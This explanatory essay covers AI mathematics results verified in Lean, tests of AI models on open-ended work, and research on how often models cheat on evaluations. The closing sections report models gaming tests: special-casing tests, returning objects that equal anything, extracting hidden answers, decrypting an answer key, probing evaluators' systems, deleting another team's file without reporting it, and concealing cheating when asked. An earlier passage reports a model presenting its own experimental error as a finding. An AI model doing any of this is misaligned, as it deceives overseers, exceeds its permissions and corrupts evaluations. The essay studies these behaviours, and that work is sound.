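In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that Lean translates a proof down to the axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows. A fairly small part of the software, the kernel, does the final check. Most projects also use Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

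A Lean check can still mislead people. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, lists four questions to ask about any Lean-checked proof, especially one written by AI. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for Alpöge's proof.

The first is whether the statement in Lean is the right one. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The example is about natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement, but not a proof of it. A more common problem is that a proof is correct but proves less than the headline result. In OpenAI's October release, about 38 of the 290 sets of Lean code didn't state the paper's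 main theorem, though OpenAI had never said they did.

This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had vetted it. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. By comparison, a recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed over 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib.

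The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors. Compiling this much code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result.

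The third is whether the code proves that statement rather than one that only looks like it. Volunteers wrote a separate file stating it using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that this statement matched the one in Alpöge's theorem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the Mathlib files used in the check were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

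He also checked which axioms the theorems depend on. An author could "prove" anything in Lean by adding it as an axiom, and a gap left in a proof also shows up as an extra axiom. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also uses.

The fourth question is whether the proof is valid. Sutherland checked all 175,187 files with Lean's own kernel, then ran checkers that other people had written separately. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, accepted nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five passed only after he raised its limit on the number of steps. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so their failure isn't evidence of a mistake.

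### Could a model have fooled the checker?

Models have exploited flaws in the software that scores their tests, so a model might also look for a flaw in Lean instead of a proof. This is plausible because past kernel bugs have made it possible to "prove" that 0 = 1. Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining problems, but he saw no sign that this was happening and expected the proof to stand.

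AI had made such bugs easier to find. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports on kernel bugs from August alone. But Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

Breitner's solution was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that any set of theorems it accepts is consistent with ordinary set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Since the software that runs con-leche could still cause a bug, he also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. This version, con-ron, is unlikely to have the same bug.

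This verification is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche and the same family of models helped write both proofs. The other checkers reduce this problem, since a false proof would have to get past all of them too. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no working code, so the proof couldn't interfere with the checkers.

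Later work made an undetected trick even less likely. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on November 25 Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, which passed six kernels. A proof that relied on an obscure bug would probably not have survived such a thorough rewrite. Liu's version doesn't rely on Lean.

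### Certain but hard to understand

Lean can confirm that every step follows, but it doesn't show which steps matter, why the method works or what else it could prove. Alpöge published no readable paper with the code. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the real figure was about 60,000.

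Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary. Sernau's compact version is more than 200 times shorter than the original, though Liu's written proof is still somewhat over 550 pages of advanced number theory. Rubinstein began a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, but its second draft still relied on 13 unproved assumptions to connect the main steps. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

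The August result shows why understanding is worth the effort, since Lamzouri's simpler argument gave new results as well as a shorter proof. Understanding the proof would also help to settle how the model reasoned. The model can't have copied it, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. But until number theorists can say which steps are new, it will be hard to tell whether the chain of √X lifts was a major new idea or a natural extension of something in the literature.

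Even so, the proof is stronger evidence of reasoning than most of the year's earlier results. When a company tries hundreds of open problems and announces the ones its model solves, those may have been the easy ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this doesn't explain the proof, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test for AI. In October 2024 Andrew Sutherland, who later ran the checks, said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet".

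### Other results and who gets the credit

AI also helped solve several other major problems in the last four months of 2026.

| Result | Announced | Human role | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 8, OpenAI | Mathematicians had developed an approach and were close to a solution | Lean |
| Unique Games Conjecture | October 6, OpenAI | Years of earlier work on the conjecture | Lean |
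| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | October 26, OpenAI | Earlier work that the proof rests on | Computer check and five outside experts |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Early November, Physical Superintelligence | A start-up built the research system, which ran an Anthropic model | Lean and human experts |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | December 2, Google DeepMind | Carlo Pagano, a mathematician, guided a team of AI agents | Computer check of the main theorems |

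The Navier–Stokes problem is about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Unique Games proof, which Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), implies that for many optimization problems, no practical algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. The Yang–Mills result shows that a theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense. It is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize, and the other half was still open in late November.

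The Aaronson–Ambainis proof shows a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be on certain tasks. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts statistics for class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital covered the new proof of this conjecture in December.

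The checks can show that these proofs are correct, but not who deserves credit for them. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

The Navier–Stokes dispute was more heated. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his progress with Alpöge and his dealings with OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge were following a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster then published a statement about OpenAI's conduct. Some commenters on the blog called his accusations serious, and one urged mathematicians to stop giving their ideas to companies' models. The comments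 don't establish what happened, but they show a new reason to distrust AI companies, which compete with some of the researchers who use their products.

The same post describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up. This clearly dates a finished proof, but people who had the ideas earlier and hadn't yet turned them into code get no credit.

The Riemann hypothesis also carries a million-dollar prize, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI and that the institute hadn't decided what to do, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

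## Work without an answer key

Lean could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it. No program can confirm the quality of a research plan, a chart or an animation in the same way, so people have to judge them. If models reason generally, much of the skill they show in mathematics should carry over to this kind of work. Tests published in November 2026 had mixed results. Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a paid professional on about four in ten freelance projects. But when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met its standard for employees on any task.

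### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI's staff graded the models' work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of such a test, in which older models were given 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

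The score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies. Epoch AI could hand the task over only at 100%, because below that someone still has to find and fix every fault. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model that scores 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to taking over the task, because it may have satisfied the easier items.

A model can have a high average score without fully completing any task. If a checklist has 20 items and a model has an independent 82% chance of satisfying each one, it will satisfy all 20 only about 2% of the time.

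The results also differ from what you would expect from benchmarks. The table compares scores on Epoch AI's own work with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index figures come from Epoch AI's newsletters.

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Epoch AI's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
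| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds were equally hard, Anthropic's newer model improved on both measures, while OpenAI's improved only on the benchmarks. Chance could explain part of this difference, since the October round had only 11 tasks, each attempted once. Still, we would expect both sets of scores to rise together if one general ability produced them.

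### An experiment that misled its author

One of the October tasks required GPT-6 Astra to test other language models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study. Astra set too low a limit on how many tokens each model could write, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

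This mistake can badly distort a result. A model that would get 80% of the questions right with a high enough limit gets only 62% if the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random. In practice, the limit probably cuts off more runs on harder questions, because they usually need longer chains of thought. The model's accuracy would then seem to collapse on hard problems, which is close to Lawsen's criticism of Apple's puzzle experiment.

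A careful researcher would have noticed that the runs had returned nothing, then raised the limit on a few of them and checked the output. This only requires suspecting that a surprising result may be your own mistake, not advanced knowledge.

In the November round, Hong found similar weaknesses in the research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In the mathematical work, by contrast, models tried hundreds of approaches and combined known tools in new ways. A failed proof usually has a step where the error is visible, which gives the model a reason to try again, but the first draft of a report can look finished even when it misses the point.

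The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes their other faults harder to fix. A model could easily improve a report by writing several versions and keeping the best, but only if it can tell which one is best.

Design tasks were also hard to grade. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The model had to work out a pattern from examples, as in an ARC puzzle, but many different charts would have been acceptable, so graders could not judge its success by checking for an exact match.

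The models did better when facts could rule out bad answers. In November two Claude models met the standard for contractors at analyzing a data center, but not the higher standard for employees. Epoch AI's work on data centers includes estimating a site's computing capacity. Outsiders may not know the true figure, but evidence can contradict a bad estimate. The October models were also better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments or interpreting results.

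Some failures come from difficulty with ordinary software rather than poor judgment. In an earlier test, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an agent had to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites. It moved some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. Anyone can check whether footnotes are in place, so the problem wasn't one of judgment. The researcher, Anson Ho, gave a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole task by the end of 2026, and 50% by the middle of 2028.

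### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models on a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with that of a paid professional. The main score, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Work that is nearly good enough gets no credit, unlike in Epoch AI's test.

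| Date | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 16% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reports the launch figure, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the November ones. On 240 projects, successes rose from 6 to about 99 in a little over a year.

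This is enough to reject the claim that models have improved only at tasks a computer can mark. No program decides whether a client would accept an animation or an architect's drawing. But it doesn't show that skill at mathematics carried over to such work, because companies also train models directly for paid work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, says the company trained the model specifically for professional tasks.

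Some of the rise may also have come from better software, because the Center for AI Safety ran the mid-2026 models with stronger agent software than before. Mazeika and colleagues had found that more than a third of the early failures involved incomplete or malformed work. An agent can avoid many such failures, without any improvement in taste, by checking that every file is there and opens properly.

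The two tests probably also require different skills. A freelancer usually starts with a client's brief, while a researcher at Epoch AI often has to decide what is worth finding out. A model could become very good at following briefs and remain poor at choosing what to research.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, describes asking Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with readers. The model made a video with a twist ending in one attempt, and he judged the video to be at the level of a human expert. This is some evidence of skill at open-ended work, but the request let the model choose whatever it did best. Epoch AI's staff can't choose their tasks that way, and neither could the models it tested.

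### Right on average and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on November 24, is a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four closely related ones. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

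The top five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. All five scored 100% when they needed only one success in repeated tries. The exam's strictest score counts a group of questions only if the model gets every question right on every attempt, and the five scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on that measure. The lowest score in a published comparison of 12 models was 18.6%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

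Each group consists of four attempts at each of four questions, or 16 answers. If a model were right 98% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 right in only 72% of groups. Even the weakest of the top five models did so in 80.5%. Their mistakes must therefore cluster in a few groups, which suggests particular weaknesses more than random error.

Most of the weaknesses involve vision. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions about visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The models that did badly on ARC puzzles shown as pictures had a similar problem. Mollick writes that current models' unevenness is no longer about simple errors, which seems truer of text than of pictures.

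Models get easy questions wrong more often on this exam than they do in general. Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The best model made at least one mistake in about one in 13 of these groups, which had been picked to be difficult for models. Rojas mistakenly treats that figure as the share of all easy questions the model gets wrong.

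The difference between usually right and always right matters a great deal at work. An assistant that handles 20 requests a day and gets each one right 98% of the time will make a mistake on about one day in three. The mistake does little harm if someone can spot it at a glance, but the assistant may save no time if finding it means redoing the work.

The exam does have an answer key, so it also shows that models can be unreliable on work that isn't open-ended. Some failures in Epoch AI's test may be of this kind, where a model can do each part of a task but doesn't get every part right in the same attempt.

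### Why training on checkable answers could leave a gap

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. DeepSeek's training ran for 10,000 rounds, with 16 attempts at each question. Even at one question per round, that makes 160,000 attempts to mark. A program can mark them quickly, but an expert who spent half an hour on each would need 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

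Developers can use another model as the marker, but DeepSeek found that the models being trained learn to exploit it. If the marker also has the preference Hong found, for models' writing over better writing by people, training on its scores will reinforce the habits that made the models' work worse.

A checker also helps after training. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. In 50 attempts it has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, and Lean can pick out the correct proof. If the same model has a one in ten chance of writing a good research plan, 50 attempts will probably produce several, but someone has to read all 50 to find the good ones. A client who gets only one plan has a 90% chance of getting a bad one. The model can therefore get better results on proofs even if it is equally skilled at both tasks.

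If this explanation is right, models should cope with long, uncertain tasks as long as the outcome is clear. Results from the strategy game Slay the Spire fit this fairly well. A player makes a long series of choices without knowing what comes next, but it is clear at the end whether they won. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. But a clear outcome doesn't make every task easy. At the hardest setting, the best model won only 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

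### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organizations will do more to determine how quickly it has effects. Such a gap would support that view, because an organization that can't automatically verify a model's work needs people to review it, which takes time.

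The mathematics of 2026 makes the word "growing" seem plausible. In about 16 months, models went from working on competition problems for school students to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, though OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's research work didn't change in the last two months of that period.

There is good evidence that AI models do worse on work without an answer key than on work with one, but only weak evidence that this gap is widening. The best evidence against a widening gap is the Remote Labor Index, on which the top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% on Epoch AI's tasks also counts against it. Neither side can show that one kind of ability is growing faster than the other, because no common scale exists for comparing a proof with an animation.

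Hong and colleagues offer another reason why progress on open-ended work may look slower than it is. A person still has to correct work that is 90% right, so steady improvement may make little practical difference until the work is good enough to use as it stands. AI has already reached that point on one of Epoch AI's tasks, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the group dropped the task from its test and now partly automates it.

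## How often models cheat, and what it does to their scores

Automatic scoring avoids the hand-grading that Epoch AI's tasks needed, but it gives a model a scoring rule to exploit. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated so often that the same runs gave estimates of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Other groups have reported cheating rates from under 1% to over 90%. The groups set different tasks, gave different instructions and counted different things as cheating, so these rates conflict less than they seem to.

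### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, not by how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR mostly pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times.

METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person t hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

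P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/2. The average value of b is roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that value, a model with an eight-hour horizon has an 86% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 35% on a 16-hour task.

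To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and it has few of these left for the best models. It has roughly 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to 4o4-ai's summary of a March 2026 METR note. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

A made-up example shows how much a few runs can matter. Suppose a model tries five tasks, of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, six times each. It succeeds without cheating in 22 of the 30 runs, fails in four, and cheats in the other four, which are all on the 16-hour task. If b is fixed at 0.6, the three ways of counting the cheating runs give these horizons.

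| The four cheating runs count as | Successes | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 22 of 30 | 16 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 22 of 26 | 29 hours |
| Successes | 26 of 30 | 46 hours |

Four runs on one task roughly triple the estimate. The estimate also becomes more sensitive as the number of failures approaches zero. No task is longer than 16 hours, but the estimate would be about 120 hours with 28 successes and about 280 hours with 29, and it would have no finite value with 30.

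METR's actual calculation also estimates b from the data, which adds uncertainty. METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once you assume this kind of curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the upward trend.

### Three answers from the same runs

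METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. It found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, so this time it also published results with those runs counted in other ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
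| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. The first result would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last would put it far ahead of every other model.

Each way of counting the runs in which a model cheated rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Dropping them avoids both assumptions but works only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely. On tasks of eight hours or more, at least 16% of successful runs in an earlier METR study involved cheating, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March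 2026)*. Dropping Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR therefore doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own scores, and the trend can't be used to tell whether Sol departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

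The problem persists. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### From a web search to a decrypted answer key

The known ways that models cheat range from a single web search to plans with several steps, and only the ones that take skill are evidence of reasoning.

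The easiest way for a model to cheat is to look up the answer. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the company Scale AI caught models using search tools to find answers to benchmark questions. Many of the benchmarks were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. When Scale AI blocked the models' access to the site, their performance fell by about 15%.

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real bugs from software projects. Programmers keep these projects in Git, a program that records every change, and in some tasks the record included changes made after the bug report. Agents searched it and found information about later versions of the code. Searching a project's history is routine for programmers, but the agents had to infer that the answer might be there. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of a related benchmark,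 SWE-bench Pro, that flagged 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes as exploits of this kind.

An agent can also write code that passes the tests without doing the job. The simplest method, called special-casing, is to check for the exact inputs in the test and return the expected outputs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports cleverer methods. Some models wrote code that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Others wrote code that returned an object defined as equal to anything the test compares it with. To think of this, a model has to understand how the test checks answers.

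GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes found hidden solutions in METR's tasks. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The second method takes planning, because the early submissions help only if the model uses that information in a later one.

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find online. Its answers are available on the internet in encrypted form. Anthropic found that in rare cases Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one without being told, then found the answer key and decrypted it.

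Models can also be very persistent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) misconfigured a security test so that it was impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers.

The cleverest of these cases look like real problem-solving, although models may have read about similar tricks in their training data. Such cases are unusual. In Kouremetis and colleagues' tests, about 96% of the cheating involved a web search when models weren't told not to cheat, so high cheating rates are mostly not evidence of clever cheating.

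### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

Researchers usually have to read a record of what the model did and judge whether it cheated. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by altering the tests in coding tasks so that no correct program could pass, which means that any model that passes must have broken the instructions. A task might be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while the altered test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime.

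The researchers made two versions of each task. One changed a single expected answer, and the other kept the original test but added a second one that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the written description and not to modify the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also removed any altered task that the original solution or an unchanged program could still pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and on 54% of those with a contradiction. On LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong answer. The models had more ways to cheat on the SWE-bench tasks because those tasks involve projects with many files and the models had more tools for them.

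Strict instructions reduced cheating much more on LiveCodeBench than on SWE-bench. On LiveCodeBench problems with a contradiction, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when the researchers told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% with looser instructions to 54% with strict ones.

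On those tasks, letting the model stop and ask for a person to intervene worked better. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks, because checking code against tests is a normal part of programming.

These rates cover only cases where models can't succeed honestly, so they don't measure how often models cheat on tasks they are able to do, which is what matters for an ordinary benchmark score.

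### Cheating on security tests

The other large studies used solvable tasks. AISI's security tests ask a model to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack and how. A second AI model checked the record of each run for rule-breaking.

Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

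| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could move each of these rates by about three percentage points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models therefore means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real.

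AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their chains of thought either. In some runs, a model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway.

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 similar puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark. The models could search the web, where people have published solutions. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three conditions. In the first, the researchers gave no instructions about cheating. In the second, they told the models to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. In the third, they listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean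 automatic failure.

| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | All passes | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Cheating means failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

With no instructions, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated. The exception, an old version of DeepSeek-R1, solved none of the puzzles.

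Kouremetis and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of pass "inflation". By this measure, GPT-5.4's score was inflated fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were clean. But the second condition suggests that this overstates the problem. When the researchers told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, GPT-5.4 got nine clean passes. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20, one more than its total, clean or not, when it was free to cheat.

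These models had been looking up answers that they could often work out themselves, so a cheated pass doesn't show whether a model has the ability being tested. For the same reason, METR may have underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol by applying its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure.

However, "clean" only means that the researchers saw no cheating in the record. The puzzles come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so a model could have seen a published solution in training and remembered part of it. The results for single models are also imprecise. Even without cheating, a model's result on a puzzle changed from one condition to another 18.9% of the time, so the researchers advise against drawing conclusions from differences of four puzzles or fewer.

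Even under the strictest instructions, eight models still got at least one pass by cheating. Web searches fell from 161 cases to 25, but attempts to read the answer from the test's own files rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such instructions as an easy first step, but consider it more reliable to cut off internet access or use unpublished puzzles.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates varied widely between models.

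| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

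An average like this can hide cheating concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. Still, a model that cheats in more than 60% of runs must cheat in most of the scenarios, so one or two unusual tasks can't explain the gap between the best and worst models.

### Why the rates differ so much

The groups define cheating differently. NIST counts any solution that violates the intent of the test's designers, whether or not the model knew that it did. AISI counts only actions that the rules forbid or that fall outside the task's scope. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows.

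The same action can be cheating under one of these definitions but not another. In Dreadnode's first condition, the models had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. Looking up the answer was cheating by NIST's definition, because the designers wanted to measure hacking skill. By AISI's definition, it depends on whether the task's scope included the web, which was unclear from the prompt.

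Gray Swan's idea of cheating is wider still. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The agent reached its goal by doing something it should not have done, though it didn't look up an answer or tamper with a test.

Cheating rates depend on the tasks as well as on how cheating is defined. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier METR results in which models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering. Models also seem to cheat more after repeated failures. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit their work after a failed test, the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

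The measured rate of cheating also depends on what researchers count. Two earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis and colleagues found much higher rates, partly because they counted failed attempts and any search that named the puzzle or the competition, even if the model never opened a solution.

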